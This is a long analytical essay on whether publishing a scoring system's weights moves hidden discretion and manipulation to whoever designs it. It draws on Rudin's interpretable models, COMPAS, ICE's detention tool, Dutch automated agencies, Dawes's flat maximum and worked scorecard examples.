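# Does making a scoring model transparent move manipulation to whoever sets its weights?

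## What a scoring system is and what the relocation claim says

A scoring system is a rule that gives points for listed facts about a person, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. Lenders use scoring systems to decide who gets a loan, welfare agencies to decide which households qualify for support, and courts and parole boards to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, trace them to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up a points sheet for predicting parole violations. Their medical example is CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A doctor can work out the score in her head by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. The yearly stroke risk is 1.9 percent for a total of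 0 and 18.2 percent for a total of 6.

People who distrust opaque computer models often recommend scoring systems as the honest alternative, since anyone who has the score sheet can redo the sum. The objection is that the power lies with whoever chose the items and their points. On this view, a transparent score only moves hidden discretion (the freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules all permit) from the loan officer or the judge to the person who designed the score.

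### A lender's scorecard

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on three items, each from 0 to 10. Payment record starts at 10 and loses one for every late payment in the past two years. Length of credit history counts one for each full year, up to ten, and so does time at the current address. The lender multiplies the three figures by their weights, 3, 2 and 1, and adds the results. A weight is the number of points a fact adds or takes away, so a late payment takes away 3 points, a year of credit history adds 2, and a year at the same address adds 1. The highest possible total is 60, and the lender makes the loan at 40 or above.

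An applicant with two late payments, five years of credit history and two years at her address scores

3 × 8 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 24 + 10 + 2 = 36

and the lender turns her down. She can check every step of that. What she cannot check is most of what people decided before the sum and after it:

| Choice, in order | What this lender decided | Can a reader of the published sheet see it? |
|---|---|---|
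| Target (the outcome the score is meant to predict) | Default, meaning three missed payments within two years | Usually not |
| Items | Payment record, credit history, time at address | Yes, but not the items the lender considered and dropped |
| Measurement | Credit history runs from the oldest account still open | The scale, seldom the counting rule |
| Weights | 3, 2 and 1 | Yes, without the reasons |
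| Cut-off | 40 | Yes |
| Who enters the data | A branch clerk, from documents the applicant brings | No |
| Who may override | The branch manager, for totals from 35 to 39 | No |

The less visible rows can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the applicant opened a student account seven years ago and has since closed it. A lender that counts from the oldest account of any kind would give her 7 for credit history, which would raise her total to 40 and get her the loan without any change to the weights. Her original total of 36 also falls inside the manager's band, so one branch might lend to her and another might not.

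Real sheets have the same structure. Rudin's lecture slides, *Scoring Systems*, reproduce one from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing that runs from 0 to 14 points. It gives one point for being male, up to three for youth, up to four for prior arrests, and two for the counties that contain Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, compared with none for a rural county. The Commission tested it against re-arrest within three years. Re-arrest is a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for something nobody can observe directly, here reoffending. It depends on the actions of the police as well as the offender.

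The Commission openly reported how the cut-off for "lower risk" would affect the results. If the cut-off were a score of 0 or 1, only 14 percent of the lower-risk group would be re-arrested, but 710 people would be wrongly predicted to reoffend for every one wrongly cleared. If the range were 0 to 7, the two kinds of error would balance, and 35 percent of the group would be re-arrested. The Commission estimated that the first range would shift 14 offenders from incarceration to probation and the second 1,052, and it expected the cut-off to fall somewhere in between. Arithmetic alone can't set the cut-off, because the choice depends on how much extra crime is acceptable in exchange for a given reduction in imprisonment.

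### Where the weights come from

People set hand-specified weights by judgment. Burgess's sheet used weights of this kind. Rudin (2018) recounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the sheet raised a man's predicted risk if he counted as a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant."

The usual alternative is to fit weights to past cases and round them. An analyst runs a regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each item goes with the target, and turns the results into whole numbers. Rounding does damage. If a regression on the invented lender's old loans returned 2.9, 2.1 and 0.4, the rounded weights would be 3, 2 and 0, and time at address would drop off the sheet although it carried some information. Rudin and Ustun object to rounding on this ground, and they wrote programs that search through whole-number weights directly.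 One of them is SLIM. In the version that Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, set out, and leaving aside a small tie-breaking term, SLIM looks for the weights that minimize

(share of past cases the score gets wrong) + λ × (number of items on the sheet)

where λ is the price of an extra item. With λ at 0.01, an item earns its place only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

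This means that no person chooses whether a weight is 2 or 3. The analyst still decides which past cases to use, what the target is, how high to set λ, which whole numbers to allow and how many false alarms to tolerate. Someone reading "3, 2, 1" on the finished sheet cannot tell whether a committee chose those numbers or a computer proved them optimal for 20,000 old loans.

### Simple is one thing, published another

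People may call a model "transparent" because they can understand it or because they can see it. Rudin distinguishes the two, counting a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, which many American courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secret but not especially complicated in form. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could interpret if Northpointe, the company behind it, released the details.

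In its documentation, Northpointe gives the formula for the violence score item by item, but with the letter "w" in place of each weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild the scores from records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that the score probably does not depend on age in the linear way the documentation describes, but they could not confirm this. A published formula, by contrast, is one whose items, weights and cut-offs anyone can read.

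An organization willing to disclose something about its scoring system still has to decide what to disclose. It can publish the formula. It can explain one decision, for example by telling an applicant that she fell 4 points short and that two more years of credit history would have closed the gap. That explanation would be true and useful even if she never saw the weights. Or the organization can justify the weights, for example by explaining why a year of credit history deserves twice the points of a year at the same address. Neither the scorecard nor the explanation of her refusal would include that justification. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that asking what to disclose, to whom and when is more useful than asking whether to disclose a decision system. The scorecard example supports their argument, since a regulator would want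 the reasons and the test results, while a refused applicant mostly needs to know how her own score was calculated.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for using models that people can read. In a 2018 paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, she criticizes the practice of using a black-box model for high-stakes decisions and building a second model to explain it.

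She argues that accuracy doesn't require complexity, because elaborate methods rarely beat simple ones by much on well-prepared tables of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. In Broward County, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

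She objects that explanations of a black box cannot be wholly faithful to it. A second model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time misdescribes it in the other 10 percent of cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Long, secret questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error. The company that sells the model profits from its secrecy but is not harmed when a mistake keeps someone in prison longer.

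Rudin proposes a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. In an opinion piece on The ALI Adviser, she went further and called transparent models "strictly better for the justice system in every possible way."

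Her recurring example is Glenn Rodríguez. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer working with the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Rodríguez had spent twenty-six years in prison for taking part, at sixteen, in a robbery that left a man dead, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The employee who filled in his form had ticked "yes" at question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong but not how much it affected his score. He compared forms with other prisoners until he learned of a man whose score had dropped from 8 to 1, on a ten-point scale, when a reassessment changed that one answer. A prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should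 change too, but nobody changed it. When he went before the board again in January 2017, the old score was still on file, but the board granted him parole.

Rudin and colleagues conclude from this that a prisoner who can see the inputs is helpless unless he can also see how the score uses them. That seems right, but the error here was in an input, which was an employee's opinion. If Northpointe had published every weight, the employee could still have ticked the same box, though Rodríguez could have proved sooner how the tick affected his score. Input errors also affect simple, open scores. Rudin and colleagues cite a California defendant who was released from jail before trial because someone had mistyped his criminal history into a very simple scoring system. They report that he then killed a bystander.

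By 2026 the claim about accuracy has held up fairly well for the kinds of data that lenders and courts use. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, ran seven methods on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Accuracy ranged from about 70 to 74 percent, and an interpretable model scored highest, though its lead was well within the noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO when it was called Fair, Isaac. He reported more than twenty years ago that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin now limits the claim to tables with noisy outcomes, where chance plays a large part in who defaults or reoffends, and to simple models optimized with modern software.

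Newer evidence weakens the idea that every method performs about equally well. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes analysts replacing traditional, more readable methods with large pretrained networks for tabular data. One such network, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 against 0.828 for XGBoost, a strong conventional method, across the 49 datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). On the eight mostly medical datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a later version of TabPFN and XGBoost each did better on four. XGBoost is itself too complicated to read, so these comparisons bear only indirectly on scorecards. Vidal and Ferry, who are sympathetic to interpretable models, also warn that a single decision tree rarely competes on complex tasks.

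### The relocation claim

Rudin's explanation of why simple models do well leaves room for the objection. She argues that many different models fit the same noisy data about equally well, and that among so many, some are bound to be simple. Someone then has to pick one. Rudin and colleagues welcome this, and write that having all the good models to choose from puts "substantially more control into the hands of human data analysts." Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, have since made it much easier to list nearly all the good decision trees for a dataset, and they count it as a benefit that users can then build in their own preferences. An analyst who wants to be fair would have the same models to choose from as one who wants to please a client.

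The relocation claim is that a transparent scoring system moves hidden discretion to another place instead of removing it. Cofone and Strandburg come closest to it in print. Automating a decision, they write, "relocates discretion" upstream, to the point where people design, develop or buy the system. Their example is Amazon, which trained a program to screen job applicants on its own past hiring. Many separate biased decisions by recruiters gave way to one design decision that built the bias in. They have automated systems of every kind in view, and they favor more disclosure. Applied to an open scorecard, the argument needs four premises:

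1. Someone must choose the weights.
2. Data and accuracy do not settle the choice.
3. A fixed formula takes freedom from those who apply it.
4. Those who want a particular result then work on the weights or the inputs.

It is close to a truism that someone must choose the weights, if setting λ and picking the target count as ways of choosing them. Whether data settle the choice is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how many equally accurate sheets exist and how differently they treat the same people. The premise that the front line loses freedom can be false. The branch manager's band leaves the manager's discretion in place, and question 19 let an employee's opinion back in as if it were a fact. The weight-setter is the person or body that chooses the target, items, weights or cut-offs. In such cases, the weight-setter gains power without the front line losing much.

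The last premise concerns motive. The argument needs it to get from discretion to manipulation, which means using control over a rule or its inputs to reach a result that the rule's stated purpose does not support, without saying so. Cofone and Strandburg give a reason to expect at least a bias toward detention. Officials hear about the defendant they released who reoffended but seldom about the one they jailed unnecessarily, so they may put too much effort into avoiding wrongful releases and too little into avoiding needless detention. On a points sheet, that could mean a heavier weight on prior arrests, which an official might choose and defend in good faith.

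People who accept all four premises still draw opposite conclusions. Some conclude that open weights invite capture, in which one interest gains lasting control of a public rule that should serve others too. A lobby that once had to win over hundreds of loan officers or judges now needs to change only one table, and publication shows it which weight to change. Others conclude that open weights allow contestation, in which a person can challenge an input, a result, a weight or a target before someone with the power to change it. Rodríguez needed a network of fellow prisoners to find out how much one answer counted, and he could have read the number on a published sheet. Much of the disagreement is about who has the time, data and legal standing to act on a weight once it is public.

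## Discretion, policy choice and manipulation told apart

Whether a scoring system moves discretion or removes it depends partly on what counts as discretion. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, defined it broadly in his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*. An official has discretion if the "effective limits" on his power still let him choose between different actions, or between acting and doing nothing. Because only effective limits count, a clerk whom nobody checks has discretion to ignore the rule book. Under a narrower definition, which covers only choices that the rules permit, the same clerk is simply breaking the rules. Davis wanted to reduce the injustice that comes from discretionary power, partly by eliminating the large share of that power he considered unnecessary.

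The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion", two of them weak and one strong. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the weak senses with a sergeant and a baseball umpire. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers must judge who they are, but he has a standard to follow. An umpire who rules that a runner reached second base has discretion because nobody can overturn the ruling. The strong sense covers a sergeant ordered to pick any five soldiers, with no standard to follow. If he picks his five friends, he hasn't disobeyed anyone, but his soldiers may still criticize the choice as unfair.

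People who work with scores can have discretion in any of these senses. The prison employee who had to say whether Glenn Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues" was using judgment under a standard. A branch manager who may approve totals from 35 to 39, with no guidance on when to do so, has strong discretion. A weight-setter told to predict default as accurately as possible also works under a standard, and a fairly strict one. But if several sets of weights predict default equally well, the instruction doesn't determine which to use, so the weight-setter has strong discretion over that choice.

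### Error, open choice and manipulation

Three questions are enough to classify most cases: whether the governing rules permit the result, whether the score's stated purpose gives a reason for it, and whether the weight-setter said openly what they were doing. A result that the rules forbid and nobody intended is an error. A choice that the rules permit and the weight-setter announces is a policy choice, even if it is unpopular. Manipulation requires both a result that the stated purpose does not support and the weight-setter's silence about it.

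Suppose a welfare agency gives points for signs of wealth, such as a motorbike or a tiled roof, and pays households that score 40 or less. When money runs short, the agency lowers the cut-off to 36 and announces that it can now afford to help only the poorest households. This is an open policy choice. A family with 38 points loses its payment but knows why, and the agency's critics can challenge the budget.

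If the agency makes the same change without telling anyone, whether it is manipulating the score depends on what it has said about the score. If it has told the public that the score identifies families in poverty, the change is manipulation. The family with 38 points is as poor as it was last month, and the agency is presenting a budget decision as a finding about the family. If the agency has always described the score as a way of ranking households so that the money reaches the poorest first, the lower cut-off fits that purpose. Keeping quiet is then bad administration, and may be unlawful, but it is not manipulation. The problem with this test is that the body that sets the cut-off often also writes the statement of purpose, and a vague enough statement would excuse almost anything. A safer test may be what applicants could reasonably take the cut-off to mean.

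A weight that favors the weight-setter's clients is harder to classify. A consulting firm might design the score for a public loan program while also working for banks whose customers mostly have long credit histories. It finds two scoring sheets that predict default equally well. One gives 2 points for each year of credit history, and the other gives 1 point and puts more weight on payment record. The firm chooses the first because its clients' customers will do better. This is manipulation rather than an ordinary use of strong discretion, because the program's purpose, though it doesn't forbid the choice, gives no reason to prefer it, and the firm is hiding its real reason. One test is whether the firm would have made the same choice if its clients' customers had been young people with short histories. The published sheet doesn't show this, since an honest firm might have chosen the same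 number. An auditor would need the firm's records of which sheets it compared and why it chose this one.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has made unannounced changes of this general kind. Since 2012 it has used an automated tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to score arrested migrants on danger to the public and risk of flight and to recommend whether to detain them. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published the tool's method for the first time, after years of records requests and a federal lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, at first said it had no records matching their requests about the risk algorithms. The documents showed that officials had changed the points for certain offenses and the thresholds between risk levels, so that some characteristics once scored as low danger now counted as moderate. They did this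 partly so that supervisors would override the tool less often. Evans and Koulish also asked for the data behind the weights and the changes, but received nothing that showed where the scoring came from.

A data analysis in a court declaration from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) indicates that the tool stopped recommending release on bond around February 2015 and stopped recommending any release around June 2017.

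ICE could defend the earlier changes by arguing that supervisors see things a score misses, so a score they keep overriding may need correcting. That argument would be more convincing with evidence that the supervisors had been right about who was dangerous. The 2017 change is much harder to defend as a measurement of risk, because after it the tool could not recommend release for anyone, however low the person scored. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that a change like this may amount to a new rule, which American agencies must usually put out for public comment before adopting. He would exempt adjustments, including changes to thresholds, that barely affect outcomes.

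### From caseworkers to system designers

The idea that officials make policy when they decide cases goes back to the political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he described public employees who deal with citizens in person and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or penalties. They have too little time for all their cases, so they develop routines, and Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out." He also thought nobody could eradicate this discretion.

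*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described two Dutch agencies where computers had removed most of the officials' discretion. At one, which awarded student grants, officials used to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept whatever the computer proposed. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, and no official assessed a case individually unless the student objected.

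The other agency collected traffic fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera recorded the speed, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for the missing sign. Bovens and Zouridis saw that the change removed the influence of officials' prejudices, but also their ability to notice that a case was unusual.

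Bovens and Zouridis argued that system designers, legal staff and IT experts had become the new equivalents of Lipsky's officials. These people never meet an applicant, but they decide which definitions to use and what a vague term in the law will mean in practice. Courts can overrule them, as an administrative court did when it rejected the way designers of the student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses in their code. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens could check them and ask designers to account for their choices. They treated the designers' power mainly as a problem of political control, because designers draft general rules and do not decide individual cases. *The Tale of Two Automated States* makes the related point that "discretion" means very different things in decisions about particular people and in choices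 about how to spend public resources.

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) revised the account and reported that the shift had gone further. Computers settled 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. IT developers seemed to have more freedom than in 2000, and data analysts, who look for patterns that suggest fraud, also had considerable freedom. In both systems even the IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules, because programmers had been adding to the software for years. The rules in a one-page scorecard are much easier to trace.

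The revision also acknowledges that in complex areas of law, officials could still influence the result through the information they entered. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line officials in such agencies kept their room for interpretation and that computers had hidden it rather than moved it. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve whatever the engineers proposed. All of this rests on a handful of case studies, most of them Dutch, and Zouridis and colleagues call for more research on how engineers and managers deal with each other.

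### Rules in code

Danielle Citron made a sharper version of the argument about American welfare systems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She wrote that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, and that the people affected cannot see or debate the new version. In her main example, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorized. The state took about two years to fix it, although a newspaper had reported the problem. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's mistakes, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds.

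Citron regards this as an accidental transfer of rulemaking power to people with neither the authority nor the expertise to use it. The summary of a talk she gave calls the programmers' discretion "vast and effectively unreviewable." They did have discretion in Davis's sense, since nobody was checking their work. In the narrower sense, most of what she found in Colorado was error rather than discretion, because the law gave no one the freedom to impose those limits on cancer patients. Nor has anyone shown that it was manipulation. Citron and Ryan Calo later wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* that programmers had coded wrong rules more often through mistake or inattention than malice.

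Programmers do have discretion in the narrow sense when a rule is vague or doesn't address a question, such as whether a closed account counts toward an applicant's credit history. Technical staff can also influence policy before anyone writes code. Citron reports that technical staff in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

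She also considers the objection that keeping human discretion merely replaces a programmer's distortions with an official's prejudice. She concedes that faulty code would probably help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official would keep harming the same group. This seems right when the faults are accidental, but a weight that someone chose to disadvantage a group would harm it as consistently as a prejudiced official does, and in every office at once.

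### Ten caseworkers and one formula

A made-up example shows what changes when a formula replaces human judgment. Suppose ten caseworkers each review the same 1,000 files, and their approval rates are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 percent, an average of 50. For simplicity, assume they all rank the files in the same order and differ only in how far down the list they approve. Then all ten approve the top 300 files and refuse the bottom 300. The outcome for the other 400 depends on which caseworker decides.

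The agency now replaces all ten with one scoring formula. Its author could have defended any approval rate from 30 to 70 percent.

| | Ten caseworkers | One formula |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two deciders on the same files | 40 points | 0 |
| Most that replacing one person can change the agency's approval rate | 4 points | 40 points |
| Average approval rate, if any of the ten might have written the formula | 50 percent | 50 percent |

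The 4 in the middle row comes from replacing the strictest of the ten caseworkers with someone who matches the most lenient. That raises one of the ten approval rates by 40 points, so the average rises by 4. But replacing a strict author with a lenient one changes the result for everybody.

Two applicants with the same file now get the same answer, which was not true before for 400 files in every 1,000. Someone who suspects that the agency is too hard on tenants can read a single sheet instead of collecting thousands of decisions from ten people, and a single correction helps every tenant.

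Applicants lose protection from one person's bad choice. If the ten caseworkers handle 10,000 similar files a year, they approve 5,000. A strict author's formula would approve only 3,000, even though it would treat all 10,000 applicants consistently. Applicants also lose the benefit of a second try. Under the old system, a file that six of the ten caseworkers would approve had an 84 percent chance of passing at least once in two tries, assuming the agency assigned it at random each time. Under the formula, applying again with the same facts achieves nothing. The agency also loses a warning sign, because wide disagreement among caseworkers suggests that the rule is unclear, and a formula produces no disagreement.

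### Does the total stay the same?

The strong version of the relocation claim is that the total amount of discretion is constant, so the weight-setter gains whatever the caseworkers lose. The weak version is that only some of it moves. Neither Bovens and Zouridis nor Citron argues for the strong version, although describing discretion as "shifting" can make it sound like a fixed quantity.

The example of the ten caseworkers doesn't support the strong version, because it assumes that the formula's author has exactly as much room as the caseworkers had. An applicant who doesn't know who will decide, or who will write the formula, therefore faces the same range of approval rates either way, from 30 to 70 percent. If a law required the author to stay between 45 and 55 percent, the range would shrink from 40 points to 10, and nobody else would gain the other 30. If the author could defend any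 rate from 10 to 90 percent, the range would double to 80 points.

A single real case in which front-line staff lost discretion and nobody gained as much would refute the strong version. Dutch traffic fines are close to such a case. Police officers and prosecutors lost the power to go easy on a speeding driver, and the agency's designers did not acquire it, because the law fixed the amount. Parliament did not gain discretion either, although a defender of the strong version could say it did. It had always been free to set fixed fines but had not done so. Its choice now has more effect, since no officer softens it, but it has no more options than before. The table shows the same difference between effect and options. A formula greatly increases how many people one choice affects, whether or not the formula's author has more options than a caseworker had. Total discretion can also increase.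 Dutch IT developers seem to have gained discretion after 2000 in agencies where caseworkers had little left to lose.

The weak version has better evidence. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of ICE's 2017 change to measure its effect. Once the tool could no longer recommend release, releases fell from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent. Officers followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, and when they ordered a release against its advice, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Whoever changed the software had a great deal of power over the outcome. Front-line staff kept some, since they still released people even though the tool could no longer recommend it. Supervisors had also influenced the tool a few years earlier, when officials adjusted its points to fit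 what supervisors were already doing.

The weak version could still be false of a particular score for several reasons. The discretion might have stayed where it was, as Jorna and Wagenaar found, with officials using the inputs to get the results they wanted. It might have moved to a different front-line official, as when sentencing guidelines shift power from judges to prosecutors, and so not be found in the weights. It might have moved to the weight-setter but no longer be hidden, if a legislature debated the weights in public and recorded its reasons. Or the weight-setter might have had little real choice, because nearly every applicant would have received the same result under any set of weights that predicted the target well.

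## How much freedom equally accurate weights leave the person who sets them

Transparency can move manipulation to whoever sets the weights only if several sets of weights fit past data about equally well. By the 1970s psychologists had good evidence that this is often the case, although they were studying whether experts predict better than simple sums.

### Dawes and the flat maximum

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared two kinds of weighted sum. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit a target in past data, usually found by regression. An improper one uses weights chosen some other way. An expert might set them by intuition, or the analyst might make them all equal or draw them at random.

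Dawes and Corrigan tried these methods on data from five earlier studies. For each study they drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the signs so that items associated with better results always added to the total. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual result, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For the regression column, the analysts fitted weights to some of the cases and tested them on others.

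| What people tried to predict | Experts or other judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students (two groups of judges) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
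| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and random weights at least matched them. Dawes attributes this to people being good at knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. Once a model has the right items with the right signs, the exact weights make little difference to its accuracy. He calls this a "flat maximum," a term he took from von Winterfeldt and Edwards, meaning that many different sets of weights are nearly as accurate as the best one.

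Equal weights don't always match regression. For the psychiatric patients, regression reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34. That data set had 11 items and about 78 patients per item, compared with nine students per item at Illinois. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per item before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. A lender with 20,000 old loans has far more than that, and would probably lose some accuracy by weighting every item equally, but it can move some way from the best weights without losing much.

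Credit scorers have long known this. The statistician David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, cited the flat maximum in arguing that elaborate methods gain little over simple ones. Ross Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, a reply to Hand from inside the credit industry, wrote that modelers use the freedom to choose a model for reasons other than fit, such as how well it will hold up as the mix of applicants changes, or how finely it lets the lender control the number of refusals. Neither reason is sinister, though an applicant reading the score sheet would hardly guess the second. According to Gayler, modelers value this freedom so much that they prefer items that make a flat maximum more likely. But he also wrote that they avoid designs in which a small, arbitrary decision would change the model a lot, because they would find the result hard to defend, and this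 limits their freedom.

### Reweighting the lender's scorecard

The hypothetical lender's scorecard, with weights of 3 for payment record, 2 for credit history and 1 for time at address, gives an idea of how much room a level hilltop leaves. Suppose another designer proposes weights of 1, 1 and 1. If the three items are uncorrelated and equally spread out among applicants, the correlation between the two totals is

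w·v / (|w| × |v|)

where w·v means multiplying the matching weights and adding up the results, and |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. So

w·v = 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6

|w| = √(9 + 4 + 1) = 3.742 and |v| = √(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.732

6 / (3.742 × 1.732) = 0.926

Dawes gives a simpler case of the same calculation: X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

The figure of 0.926 is also the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which is 22.2 degrees. Suppose the weights that best predict repayment lie midway between them, at roughly 5, 4 and 3. Each sheet is then 11.1 degrees from the best weights, which gives a cosine of 0.981. Both sheets therefore keep 98 percent of the highest correlation possible with these items. If the best weights correlate at 0.40 with repayment, both sheets correlate at 0.39, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

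They don't approve the same people, though. Suppose the lender approves the top fifth of applicants and that the totals follow a bell curve. The share of applicants in the top fifth on both sheets is

0.20 − (1/2π) × ∫ exp(−z² / (1 + cos t)) dt, with t running from 0 to θ

Here θ is the angle in radians, 0.388, and z is the height of the cut-off in standard deviations, 0.842. The integral comes to 0.271, and dividing by 2π gives 0.043, which leaves 0.157. Out of 1,000 applicants, each sheet approves 200. Both approve the same 157, and each approves 43 whom the other refuses. The same method gives the results for other approval rates:

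| Share of applicants approved | Approved under 3, 2, 1 (per 1,000) | Of these, refused under 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 500 | 62 (12 percent) |
| One in five | 200 | 43 (22 percent) |
| One in twenty | 50 | 16 (31 percent) |

When loans are scarcer, a larger share of successful applicants owe their success to the choice of weights. Most applicants get the same decision under either set of weights. But the 43 who lose their loans under equal weights tend to have good payment records and short stays at their current address, while the 43 who replace them tend to have poor payment records and long stays. A designer who knows which kinds of people frequently move house can predict who will gain.

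These figures assume that the items are uncorrelated, but in practice someone who pays on time is also likely to have a long credit history. If every pair of items correlates at 0.3, the two totals correlate at 0.965 and only about 15 percent of the approved fifth changes. Weights matter most when applicants who do well on one item tend to do badly on another. If every pair correlates at −0.3, the totals correlate at only 0.81 and about 35 percent of the approved fifth changes. Dawes therefore limited his claim to items that don't correlate negatively.

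The figures also assume that the items are equally spread out, and when they aren't, a published sheet can mislead its readers. Suppose most applicants score 9 or 10 for payment record, with a standard deviation of 1, while credit history has a standard deviation of 3. With weights of 3 and 2, a typical difference between two applicants is worth 3 × 1 = 3 points on payment record and 2 × 3 = 6 on credit history. Credit history would then do more to decide who gets a loan, though someone who read "3, 2, 1" would naturally think payment record counted most. Readers would need data on the applicants to discover this.

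### How analysts fit whole-number scores

An analyst using SLIM, Ustun and Rudin's program for finding whole-number weights, first lists the weights it may use. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) allowed 0 to 9, 25, 50 and 100 for a reoffending score for prisons in Catalonia. The program then divides the possible scoring sheets into groups and calculates the lowest error that any sheet in each group could have. It discards a group if that error is higher than the error of the best sheet found so far. If the search finishes, the program has proved that no permitted sheet fits the past cases better. If time runs out, it reports how far its best sheet might be from the optimum.

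The search for weights often reaches its time limit before it finishes. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) ran SLIM on 21 public datasets with a six-hour limit, and it finished on seven. None of Singh and Castillo's ten four-hour runs finished, though most of the improvement came in the first half hour. When a search doesn't finish, the scoring sheet that an agency publishes depends partly on when the analyst stopped it.

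This may not cost much accuracy. Jung and colleagues compared SLIM with a much cruder recipe, which they call select, regress and round:

1. Select a few items by adding, one at a time, whichever improves the fit most.
2. Run a regression on those items.
3. Rescale the results to run from −3 to 3 and round them to whole numbers.

Both methods averaged 86 percent accuracy across the 21 datasets. Rounding lowered performance by less than one percentage point on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, so Rudin and Ustun's objection to rounding seems to have mattered little here. On the same measure, simple rules with five items averaged 87 percent and random forests, a more complex method, averaged 92 percent.

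On bail decisions, simple rules came much closer to matching complex ones. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city, where a judge had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial or set bail. The only legal consideration was the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. A rule that used two facts, age and earlier missed court dates, did nearly as well as models that used all 64. Jung and colleagues estimated that judges following this rule could have released 79 percent of defendants, instead of 69 percent, with about the same share missing court. The estimate depends partly on assumptions about what detained defendants would have done if released, but it changed little when the researchers varied those assumptions.

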